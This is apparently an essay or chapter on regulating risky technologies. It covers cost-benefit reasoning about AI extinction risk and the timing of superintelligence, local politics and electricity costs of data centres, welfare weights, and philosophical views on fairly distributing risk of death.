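Society can also pay for safety directly. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's national income per head. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce AI's existential risk, even if future generations are given no weight. A government that cannot decide whether to slow AI down therefore still has a reason to fund safety research.

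### Superintelligence for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today and argues against long delays in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

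His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching raises average life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any extinction risk below about 97%.

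That figure ignores the possibility of waiting until AI is safer, so Bostrom adds it in a second model. If the starting risk is p, safety research reduces it at a continuous rate s, and people die at rate m before the launch and n after it, the best delay in years is

(1/s) × ln[p(m + s)/(m − n)]

With Bostrom's life expectancies, m is 1/40 and n is 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

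Suppose the starting risk of extinction is 50% and research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. In the first year, waiting lowers the risk by about five percentage points, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile at first, but each further year removes less risk. The best delay is about nine years, after which the risk of extinction is still 19%.

If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, the best delay is less than two years, because most of the reduction comes early. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because people would die during a delay that added very little safety.

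In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research can speed up once researchers have a working system to test. In many of these models, the best strategy is to move quickly until such a system exists, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The length of the pause can also depend on test results, much as the regulator in the two-period example waits for research. However, the tests in his model can seldom distinguish a 10% risk of extinction from a 20% one.

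He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects or less careful countries. It could also let computing power build up, so that progress jumps dangerously when the pause ends. For these reasons, he does not claim that his models support any particular policy.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, critics pointed out that Bostrom's models ignore outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. One critic thought he should have paid more attention to medical research that does not need superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify waiting longer. The case for haste is much weaker if a safer route can also provide the 1,400-year life expectancy.

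### Counting future generations

Bostrom's 97% limit depends on leaving out people not yet born. Suppose that humanity's future after today's people is worth an extra F years of life per living person. Extinction would destroy that future, but never building superintelligence would not. Launching is then worthwhile only if the risk is below 1,360/(1,400 + F). If F is 1,400, so that all future generations together count as much as the long lives of today's people, the limit falls from 97% to 49%. If F is 140,000, it falls to just under 1%.

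Critics in the LessWrong discussion argued that people now alive care about the survival of humanity, so even an analysis of their interests should include it. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the narrower view as a complete ethics and that governments give much less weight to distant generations than to current citizens. He is probably right about governments, but people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom says in his preface that he had planned a second analysis of how to minimise extinction risk but set it aside for length.

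Counting future generations can also favour taking more risk. In Jones's model, if AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1% to 3.1% at an η of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would live longer too and more of them would be alive at any time. In a simpler example, Jones shows that doubling every future lifespan could justify a 50% chance of extinction for someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing without discounting.

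That conclusion holds only if the choice is between building AI now and never building it. If humanity could build equally beneficial but safer AI 50 years later, future generations would still receive nearly all the benefits, but people who died during the delay would miss them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce extinction risk and future people count morally. So for someone who gives future generations much weight, the strongest case for haste is that delay would not make AI safer, or that other dangers would grow in the meantime.

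Developers may also take more risk than is good for humanity even if they fear extinction themselves. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity should. He warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger, presumably because people are more willing to launch a system they think is safer.

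### Whether distant risks crowd out present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, thinks these calculations direct attention to the wrong problems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks matter. But multiplying even a small chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people gives a result that outweighs any present harm, including discrimination and human rights violations. The probabilities are also falsely precise, because they come from experts' opinions about events that have never happened.

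They also argue that a focus on extinction suits AI companies. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Rules against present harms, however, would cost the companies money now. This argument seems too cynical about some of the proposals above, since a speed limit or a tax on use would also reduce profits. It is a better criticism of companies that fund research on distant risks while resisting rules against present harms.

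The criticism of the mathematics applies to calculations that rely on vast numbers of future people, but not to Jones's case for safety spending, which holds without them. Leaving future people out also does not always direct attention to present harms, since Bostrom left them out and arrived at a case for moving quickly.

There is less evidence that attention to distant risks takes resources away from present ones. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, has spent $336m on AI safety research, but this does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to preventing discrimination. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about extinction risk did not reduce concern about AI's immediate harms. However, the experiments measured public opinion,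 and legislators and funders have limited time and money even when the public worries about both kinds of risk.

Some measures would address both present and delayed harms. The disasters in Acemoglu and Lensman's model include disinformation and cyberattacks, so keeping AI out of the most dangerous uses until there is more evidence could protect people both now and later.

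## When few gain and many bear the cost

While a regulator waits for evidence, interested parties will try to influence its decision, and one side often tries much harder than the other. In the running example, at a discount rate of 3%, each of the thousand gains about £149,000 in present value if the regulator allows the technology. Each of the million loses £600 in year 60, which is worth £102 today. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the American economist Mancur Olson, explains why the thousand will lobby and the million will not.

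Suppose a campaign can change the chance of approval by one percentage point. A one-point rise is worth £1,490 to each owner, so one of them might pay for a modest campaign alone. A one-point fall is worth about £1m to the million victims together but only £1 to each, which is too little to justify the time it takes to read a leaflet. Each victim would also benefit from a successful campaign whether or not she had helped, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

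Owners are also tempted to let others pay, but in a small group people notice who has not paid, and one large member may gain enough to make paying the whole cost worthwhile. Olson thought that large groups organise mainly when they can offer something to members only, as trade unions and professional bodies do with insurance and journals. Most of the million people who would be harmed cannot organise at all, because they have not been born.

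### When scattered groups win

In the 1970s, the political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning to benefits as well as costs. He sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs each fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many, and expected each combination to produce a different kind of politics.

| | A few people gain a lot | Many people gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay a lot** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as employers and unions do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: an industry resists a rule that would help the public, such as a car-safety standard |
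| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics: an industry wins a favour that few people notice, such as a sugar tariff | Majoritarian politics: parties compete over something nearly everyone pays for and receives, such as state pensions |

In the running example, allowing the technology would be client politics. Forbidding it would be entrepreneurial politics, because the thousand would lose a lot and each of the million would gain a little.

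Industries sometimes fail to defeat rules of the entrepreneurial kind, although Olson's logic suggests they should nearly always succeed. In 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader published a book on dangerous American cars. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in 1966. Congress passed a federal car-safety law that year. It also tightened limits on car exhaust in 1970 despite carmakers' opposition, and deregulated air fares in 1978 although most large airlines objected. Wilson attributed such victories to politicians, journalists and campaigners, who can win votes or fame by speaking for people who would never organise themselves. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), Gunnar Trumbull argued that these victories are common, partly because the public distrusts narrow interests that have no wider allies.

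Other evidence is less encouraging. In a 2014 study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy with what different groups wanted. Once they allowed for the views of affluent people and organised interests, the average citizen's preference had almost no detectable effect on whether a change was adopted. Nader also had an advantage that a campaigner for the million would lack, because people had already died in the cars he criticised and their families could vote.

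### Data centres

Data centres, which run AI and other online services, reverse the pattern of the running example. People all over the world use the services, while the noise and loss of land fall on one town. The companies also have a lot at stake, so Wilson's table predicts a fight between two organised sides.

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures on data centres, put to voters in ten US states on 3 November 2026. The industry lost 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures limiting or opposing data centres, including 17 full or partial bans, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects. Nine of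 the 41 measures were non-binding.

The places that voted were not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where somebody already cares about the subject. But the opposition extends well beyond 41 towns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that in Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, 71% of people polled in October favoured a temporary ban on building more data centres.

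These results fit Olson's logic, but they do not prove that concentrated costs explain the opposition. The neighbours of a data centre also bear their costs now, can see their source, and have a vote. None of this is true of the million in the running example, so the ballots cannot show which of these differences matters most.

The usual complaints, according to Trapnell, are demand for water and electricity, noise from cooling systems and generators, land use, and strain on local grids. Tax breaks also cause resentment. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that the Texas sales-tax exemption for data centres will cost the state nearly $3.3bn. A campaigner there told her that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

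Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* sets out the industry's case that data centres bring construction work and well-paid jobs, and that a single large campus can become one of a county's biggest taxpayers. Supporters add that if the United States stopped building, it would lose its lead in AI to rival countries. The benefit of keeping that lead, if it is real, goes to the whole country and not especially to the host town, so a national politician and a local voter can disagree even if both judge their own interests correctly.

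### Electricity bills

The data centre industry has better evidence on household bills than its critics usually admit. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) find in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data centres lowered average household rates in the United States between 2015 and 2024. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, but their reasoning is standard economics. Much of a household's bill pays for power lines and other fixed costs, and a large new customer shares those costs.

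Companies may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centres appear to lower prices. To address this, the researchers used the interstate highway plan of 1947. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow the highways, so states with more miles in the plan attracted more data centres. The researchers argue that, after accounting for population and the size of the economy, the plan has no other connection with today's electricity prices. They calculate that growth in data centres from 2019 to 2024 reduced the average household's rates by about 6%. The effect is about half as large when they use data from those years only.

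Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), however, find in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* that growth in data centres between 1995 and 2020 raised electricity prices in the counties that hosted them. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng estimate the rise at about 5% in the places where they could measure it, according to Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the average price across a state can fall even if prices near the data centres rise.

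Past averages are also a poor guide where power is now scarce. PJM, the largest American grid, serves 65 million people and holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in future years. Its independent monitor calculates that existing and expected data centres added $29.4bn to the cost of the last four auctions (Utility Dive, 2026). They accounted for $6.3bn of the $16.4bn total in the July 2026 auction, according to *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (Southern Maryland News Net, 2026). Divided evenly among those 65 million people, $6.3bn would be about $97 each for one year of supply, though businesses will pay some of it.

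In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled 371 announced data-center projects in Texas. In one representative case, the projects raised household electricity costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $200 a year for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. About two thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges.

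Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their result. Although the industry is probably right about most of the past decade, its critics are probably right about grids like PJM today.

The cost to PJM's customers is spread across many people, like the £600 in the running example. A town that bans a data centre avoids the noise, but if the company builds elsewhere on the same grid, the town's residents still pay a share of the higher price.

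### Pollution and jobs

Zhou and colleagues find that new gas generators near the data centres would reduce the increase in Texans' electricity bills to 0.92 cents. But pollution from gas generators can harm people's lungs.

Gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel. Between April and July 2026, the amount above the site was about 50% higher than in the two previous years, a more unusual increase than at any of the 655 other urban locations they checked. About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Three quarters of them are Black, and 27% live below the poverty line, compared with 10% in the county where the turbines stand. Two thirds live in Tennessee, although Mississippi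 authorised the turbines.

The researchers estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year through fine particles that form in the air. This figure leaves out the direct effects of nitrogen dioxide, and would nearly double under a more recent estimate of how deadly the particles are. About 82% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, and half occur more than about 150 km from the site. So the turbines place a concentrated burden on their neighbours while also spreading harm thinly across many states, where the people who fall ill will not know the cause.

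A device that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust would prevent most of this harm. On a new turbine, it would prevent damage worth about 1.5 to 1.6 times its cost over 30 years. But only 18% of the deaths occur in Mississippi, so the state's residents would avoid less than 30 cents of damage for each dollar spent. The state treats the turbines as temporary and does not require the device on them.

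Brookings summarises a study by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, who compared places that received a data centre with places where companies had announced one and then cancelled it. A typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs over a decade. Wages did not change, but house prices rose by 2% to 5%, which is good for homeowners and bad for tenants. Several large technology companies donate to Brookings, but these findings do not favour them.

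Yue and Zeng found larger average gains, with employment up by about 3.5% and wages by 5%, but almost entirely in metropolitan counties. Rural counties saw no measurable growth in jobs or businesses. Alvarez and colleagues also found more employment and higher incomes, but caution that companies choose places that are already promising. Bahar and Wright address this problem fairly directly by using cancelled projects as a comparison, which is a reason to prefer their smaller figure. For a rural town, a hundred jobs and some tax revenue may not be worth the noise and higher prices, even if the data centre benefits the country as a whole.

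### How adding up pounds hides who pays

A standard cost-benefit analysis of Southaven would include the value of 4.4 deaths in the costs and the value of the computing in the benefits, then take the difference. The result would be the same if all the deaths occurred among the company's shareholders.

The compensation test makes this seem more acceptable than it is. At 3%, the technology in the running example passes because the thousand could set aside £102m to compensate the million in full and still be £47,000 better off each. But the test approves the technology whether or not they pay. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the test is either unnecessary or unconvincing. If the winners do compensate the losers, nobody loses and no special test is needed, but if they don't, the mere possibility of compensation is little comfort to the losers.

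John Hicks, one of the economists after whom the test is named, replied that if a government makes many decisions this way, the person who loses from one will probably gain from others, and almost everyone will be better off in the long run. This is a good argument when the losers vary more or less at random from one decision to the next. It fails if the same people keep losing, for example because polluting industries look for cheap land, which is where poorer people live.

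Analysts also have to put a price on danger, and they usually ask how much people would pay to avoid it. Suppose each of 10,000 people faces a one-in-10,000 risk of death, so that one of them can be expected to die. If each would pay £200 to remove the risk, the analyst values the life saved at £2m. In a poorer town, where people can afford only £100 each, the same calculation gives £1m. A dangerous factory would then appear to do half as much damage in the poorer town, though it would kill just as many people. (Whether choosing that town would wrong its residents is a further question.)

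In practice, American agencies rarely go this far. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (Blomquist, 2025) quotes the economist Joseph Aldy, who points out that the agencies apply one value of life to everybody, whatever their income. This gives poorer people more weight than their own willingness to pay would, but it can still work against them if they have to pay for their own protection. A rule that costs each resident of the poorer town £150 would pass if officials valued its benefit to each resident at £200, even though residents would pay only £100 for it.

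### Welfare weights

A welfare weight corrects for the fact that a pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. It uses the same η as the Ramsey rule:

weight = (average income ÷ the person's income)^η

With an η of 1.25, someone on half the average income has a weight of 2^1.25, or about 2.4, so a £1 loss to them counts as £2.40. The table compares this with the values used in British and American guidance.

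| Income | η = 1.25 (recommended for the UK) | η = 1.3 (UK guidance in June 2026) | η = 1.4 (US guidance of 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the average | 5.7 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Half the average | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the average | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Suppose the thousand in the running example have average incomes and the million have half the average income of their own time. At a discount rate of 3%, the weight raises the present value of the harm from £102m to £242m. The benefits are still £149m, so the regulator should now forbid the technology.

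Nobody can know the victims' incomes in year 60, but an official can work out how low they would have to be to change the decision. The technology fails if they are below about 74% of the average. It also fails if the victims have average incomes and the thousand beneficiaries have twice the average, because the weighted benefits then fall to £63m.

The discount rate and the weight both adjust for differences in income, but between different people. The wealth effect in the discount rate accounts for the difference between the average person in year 60 and the average person today, while the weight accounts for the difference between a victim and the average person of her own time. Using both therefore does not count the wealth effect twice.

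If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, the average person in year 60 will be 2.44 times as rich as the average person today. With an η of 1.25, the wealth effect reduces the value of a pound in year 60 to 33p. A victim on half that year's average income will be only 1.22 times as rich as today's average person, and comparing the two directly gives a value of 78p for her pound. Multiplying 33p by her weight of 2.4 gives the same result. An official would double-count growth only by comparing the victim with today's average and then also discounting for growth.

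### What officials do

UK guidance already allows welfare weights, but Freeman and Groom found in their review for the Treasury that departments use them inconsistently. They want officials to apply weights routinely, with an η of 1.25 for both the weights and the discount rate. The two values now differ slightly, although they describe much the same thing. They also want the Treasury to consider carefully whether "average" should mean the mean or the median. High earners pull the mean above the median, so using the mean gives a person on a low income a larger weight.

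In November 2023, the White House budget office allowed American agencies to use weights, in the same revision of its guidance that lowered the discount rate (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Agencies could treat a weighted result as their main estimate if it was at least as informative as the unweighted one, which they also had to publish. The permission applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and ended in February 2025, when the budget office withdrew the 2023 guidance.

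Many economists had opposed the change from the start. Blomquist, one of nine experts the budget office asked to review the draft, reports that most of them did not want weighted figures as the main estimate. Some thought analysts could seldom tell who finally pays for a rule, because companies pass costs on to customers and workers. If an analyst weights the benefits to the poor but overlooks the costs that reach them, the result may favour a rule that makes them worse off. Others thought politicians should choose the weights. Christina Romer asked agencies to show costs and benefits for each income group before applying any weights, so that readers could distinguish the evidence from the effect of η.

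Romer's suggestion would be an improvement with or without weights. But leaving weights out is still a political choice, because counting every pound equally amounts to setting η at zero. That choice is especially awkward for a government that uses the Ramsey rule, because the government then discounts later people's losses on the grounds that they will be richer on average, but gives no extra weight to the losses of those who will be poor.

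### Whether taxes would do it better

In 1994 the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that governments should choose efficient rules and use taxes and benefits to help the poor. They reasoned that a rule favouring people with low incomes discourages work just as a tax does, and also wastes resources.

Welfare weights can produce this kind of waste. With a weight of 2.4, officials would approve a project that cost people on average incomes £2 for every £1 it gave to people on half the average. If taxes and benefits can deliver £1 to the poorer group at a cost of £1.50, including administration and lost work, the same £2 would give them £1.33. In the running example, forbidding the technology would leave everyone worse off than allowing it, taxing the thousand £102m and keeping the money in a fund for the million.

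The argument depends on the government making the transfer. Zachary Liscow objected in *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018) that legislatures often fail to, leaving the poor with uncompensated losses from efficient rules. Olson's logic helps explain this failure, since a group too scattered to stop a technology is also too scattered to win compensation for the damage. In the running example, the payment would also have to stay in the budget for sixty years. Ordinary taxes and benefits are a clumsy way to compensate the victims of a particular technology because they depend on income, not on who was harmed.

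So the choice between weights and transfers should depend on whether anyone will compensate the victims. If the thousand must pay into a fund that later governments cannot spend, the regulator can rely on the unweighted figures, at least for losses that money can make up for. If nobody will pay, the regulator should use the £242m figure, because the £102m figure is calculated as if the victims had average incomes.

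## When an unequal share of risk is unfair

Welfare weights account for how poor the losers are, but not for whether a risk falls on a few people or on many. To examine this separately, suppose a regulator is considering three technologies that affect the same million people and each cause ten deaths on average.

| Technology | What it does | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|
| Known victims | Kills ten people whom everyone can name in advance | None |
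| Scattered risk | Gives each person a separate 1-in-100,000 risk of death | About 1 in 22,000 |
| Shared fate | Has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing all million together | 99.999% |

Utilitarians who count expected deaths see no difference between the three technologies. The usual defence of their method is that it saves the most lives in the long run. If a regulator approved 1,000 scattered-risk technologies, each affecting a different million people, close to 10,000 people would die, because good and bad luck would nearly cancel out. Hansson objects that this does not happen with rare, very large accidents. If the regulator approved 1,000 shared-fate technologies instead, there would be a 99% chance that nobody died and a 1% chance that at least a million people did.

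### Fair chances

Many people would call the known-victims technology the worst of the three, because the ten had no chance of surviving. The economist Peter Diamond gave the classic argument for this view in 1967. In a simple version, two people need a medicine and there is only one dose. Giving it to the first person and tossing a coin for it both save one life, but the coin toss seems fairer because it gives the second person a chance too. By the same reasoning, if a technology must kill ten people, the regulator should draw lots among the million so that everyone faces the same risk, even though ten people would still die.

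A chance is worth nothing to someone who has lost the draw, so it is not obvious why an equal chance matters. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) distinguish two explanations in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* A lottery may matter only because it prevents favouritism, in which case an impartial official does not need one. Or an equal chance may be a fair share of something valuable, which the loser received despite losing.

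One objection to the second explanation is that it would require the official to keep tossing the coin. Once the coin lands, one person has no chance left, and another toss would make their chances equal again. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2010) cites a reply from Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who argue that a decision can take account of the past. Both people have already had an equal chance, so the official doesn't need to toss again.

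Treating one person fairly can mean that more people die. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The only person who can repair it would face a 90% risk of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 risk. Counting expected deaths favours sending the repairman, since that would cause 0.9 deaths on average and releasing the gas would cause ten. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. But about nine more people would die on average, which is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness to one person.

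A risk that falls on a few people is not always unfair to them, because they may have chosen it. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, compares base-jumping with urban cycling and supposes that each kills the same number of people. He thinks a government with money for only one safety programme should spend it on the cyclists, because the base-jumping deaths fall on a few daredevils who chose a much greater risk. Unlike the base-jumpers, the ten known victims did not choose a greater risk.

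### Even risks and catastrophes

Spreading a risk evenly can make a disaster more likely. Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for even risks conflicts with a preference for avoiding catastrophes. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* uses a two-person case, which makes the argument easier to follow. Let u(k) be the value of an outcome in which k people die, so that u(0) is the highest.

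1. Suppose Ann will certainly die and Bob is safe. The value of this is u(1).
2. Suppose instead that each has a separate 50% risk. There is a 25% chance that nobody dies, a 50% chance that one does and a 25% chance that both do. The average is still one death, and the value is ¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2).
3. Anyone who prefers the even risks must think this second value is greater than u(1). Subtracting ½u(1) from both sides and doubling gives ½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1).
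4. That person must therefore prefer a 50% chance of two deaths to one certain death.
5. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes has the opposite preference, so nobody can consistently have both.

The conflict arises because evening out independent risks raises the chance that both people die, here from zero to 25%. It disappears if Ann and Bob toss a coin to decide which of them dies, since their risks are then equal and exactly one of them dies. Step 3 also assumes that only the number of deaths matters. Someone who values fair chances for their own sake can dislike catastrophes and still choose the even risks, if the gain in fairness seems large enough.

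For the three technologies, Keeney's conflict makes little practical difference to the choice between known victims and scattered risk. With a million separate risks, the number of deaths would be between 4 and 17 about 97% of the time, which is hardly more catastrophic than ten deaths. Only the shared-fate technology could cause a catastrophe, and concern for fair chances gives no reason to reject it, since everyone faces the same 1-in-100,000 risk as under scattered risk.

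Whether deaths are worse when they happen together depends on how they affect the people left behind. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, recall an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of four aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Schelling thought they should all take the same plane. Each person's chance of surviving is the same whether or not they split up, but if they fly together, probably none of them will be left to grieve for the others. In Stefánsson's version of the two-person case, however, Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village, and losing both would be far more than twice as bad as losing one. The death of a million people would be similar on a much larger scale, because it could destroy the institutions that everyone else relies on.

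Surveys give conflicting evidence about how much people want to avoid catastrophes. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), a reply to Keeney, reported that most respondents wanted to avoid catastrophes more than they wanted even risks. But of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 showed people accepting the more catastrophic option, three showed them avoiding it and three were mixed. The questions were hypothetical and mostly involved fewer than 1,000 lives. The answers also changed with the wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 78% of people chose to gamble with 600 lives when the question described the results as deaths, while 72% chose the safe option when it described the same results as lives saved.

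### Judging by how things turn out

Drawing lots makes a policy fairer ex ante, judged by the chances people face beforehand. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish this from fairness ex post, which concerns who actually dies. Judged ex post, a policy that spreads risk across many people is much like one whose victims are known in advance. About ten people die either way and everyone else lives, and the only difference is whether anyone knew beforehand who would die.

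Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that not knowing the names should not change the decision. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. Each child's wellbeing is 1 with perfect sight and lower with impaired sight.

| | If the coin lands heads | If it lands tails | Average for each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
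| Risky medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine gives each child a better prospect, so both children's guardians would ask for it if they did not know how the coin would land. But suppose Teresa cares enough about the worse-off child that she would choose the equal medicine if she knew the coin would land heads. She would also choose it if she knew the coin would land tails. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it would be irrational for her to choose anything else, since she already knows what she would choose with full information.

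They allow one exception. If an equal chance is valuable in itself, the outcome of the risky medicine is one child with poor sight who had a fair chance of perfect sight. Teresa may find that acceptable, in which case choosing the risky medicine would be consistent with full information.

Suppose each of the three technologies also gives every one of the million people a benefit worth £50. A regulator who would refuse to kill ten named people for these benefits also has a strong reason to refuse scattered risk. Strictly, the principle does not apply to scattered risk, because there is a 1-in-22,000 chance that nobody dies, and a regulator who knew that nobody would die would approve. But it would be odd to rest the decision on such a small chance. The principle gives no guidance on shared fate, because full information would almost certainly favour approval, but there is a very small chance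 it would show that approval would kill a million people.

Bovens sorts these disagreements by what each evaluator worries about. In his middle case, the number of deaths is fixed in advance, which approximates scattered risk well enough in a population of a million.

| Main worry | Technologies it counts against |
|---|---|
| Some people have worse chances than others | Known victims |
| Everyone may die at once | Shared fate |
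| Some people die while others do well | Known victims and scattered risk |
| People have to gamble with their lives | Scattered risk and shared fate |

The last worry seems perverse here, because acting on it would mean choosing an option that is certain to kill ten people, and Bovens finds it inhumane as a rule for food safety. It makes more sense for an entrance exam, where the strongest applicants would rather be sure of a place than depend on luck.

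### What each person could reject

According to contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is right only if it follows a rule that no individual could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them together. They would save one person's life before curing any number of headaches, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as that of someone who would otherwise die.

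Contractualists disagree about which complaints count when the harm is uncertain. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses a case from Johann Frick, who judges complaints ex ante. In Frick's case, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

- The first saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The second gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
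- The third cures 999,000 children and fails for 1,000 who can be identified in advance.

Frick prefers the second vaccine. Suppose Ann were the only patient, and full health scored 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine would give her 8 and the second an average of 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her the second vaccine, and the same is true of every other child. If one of them dies, the doctor can still say that the choice was the best one for that child at the time, but could not say this to the 1,000 children whom the third vaccine would fail.

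An ex post contractualist would choose the first vaccine. With the second, about 1,000 children will die, and any one of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

The two versions also differ on scattered risk. If people would pay £200 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, as in the earlier example, they should pay about £20 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the technology imposes that smaller risk on each person and gives each of them £50, everyone is better off ex ante, so Frick's theory would allow it. Ex post, somebody will almost certainly die so that the others can each have £50, and that person's complaint is far stronger than theirs.

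This could rule out much of ordinary life. People drive to restaurants and order parcels, and across a whole country these habits are almost certain to kill somebody. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they count actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates. If they count only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their theory differs from cost-benefit analysis.

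Ex post contractualists have a good answer for some of these risks. Banning ambulances would also kill people, and their complaints would be as strong as those of the pedestrians whom ambulances hit. That answer does not work for a trip to a restaurant. Rüger suggests reducing a complaint by the chance that anyone will suffer the harm, but for scattered risk that chance is 99.995%, so this hardly reduces the complaint. He also notes that an ex post contractualist could let very large effects on overall wellbeing override individual complaints, although he dislikes this solution because it leaves the theory with little role. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen takes a middle position and counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with.

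Rüger's main objection to Frick involves a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let the villain either shoot the person in the last box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whom flying glass will disfigure slightly. If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, then under contractualism you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the last one. Suppose an unharmed life scores 10, a disfigured one 9.5 and death 0. Sacrificing the person in the last box then gives every hostage an average score of 9.62, and saving that person gives 9.52. Under Frick's theory, you may therefore let one person die to spare 25 others a minor injury. Rüger thinks this is the kind of adding up of small harms that contractualism was meant to prevent.

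Frick's best reply is that every hostage would ask you to take that gamble, so it is hard to see for whose sake you would refuse. But whether the gamble is in everyone's interest depends on how you identify the hostages. It is in the interest of each hostage identified by name, but not of the hostage identified as whoever is in the last box. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle behind Frick's reply is incompletely defined, and that on one reading it amounts to a version of utilitarianism.

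Frick excuses ignorance about who will be harmed only when finding out would cost too much. If a cheap test would reveal which ten people a technology will kill, a regulator cannot skip the test and treat the risk as spread across the population. This condition matters for technologies that harm people with a particular gene or illness.

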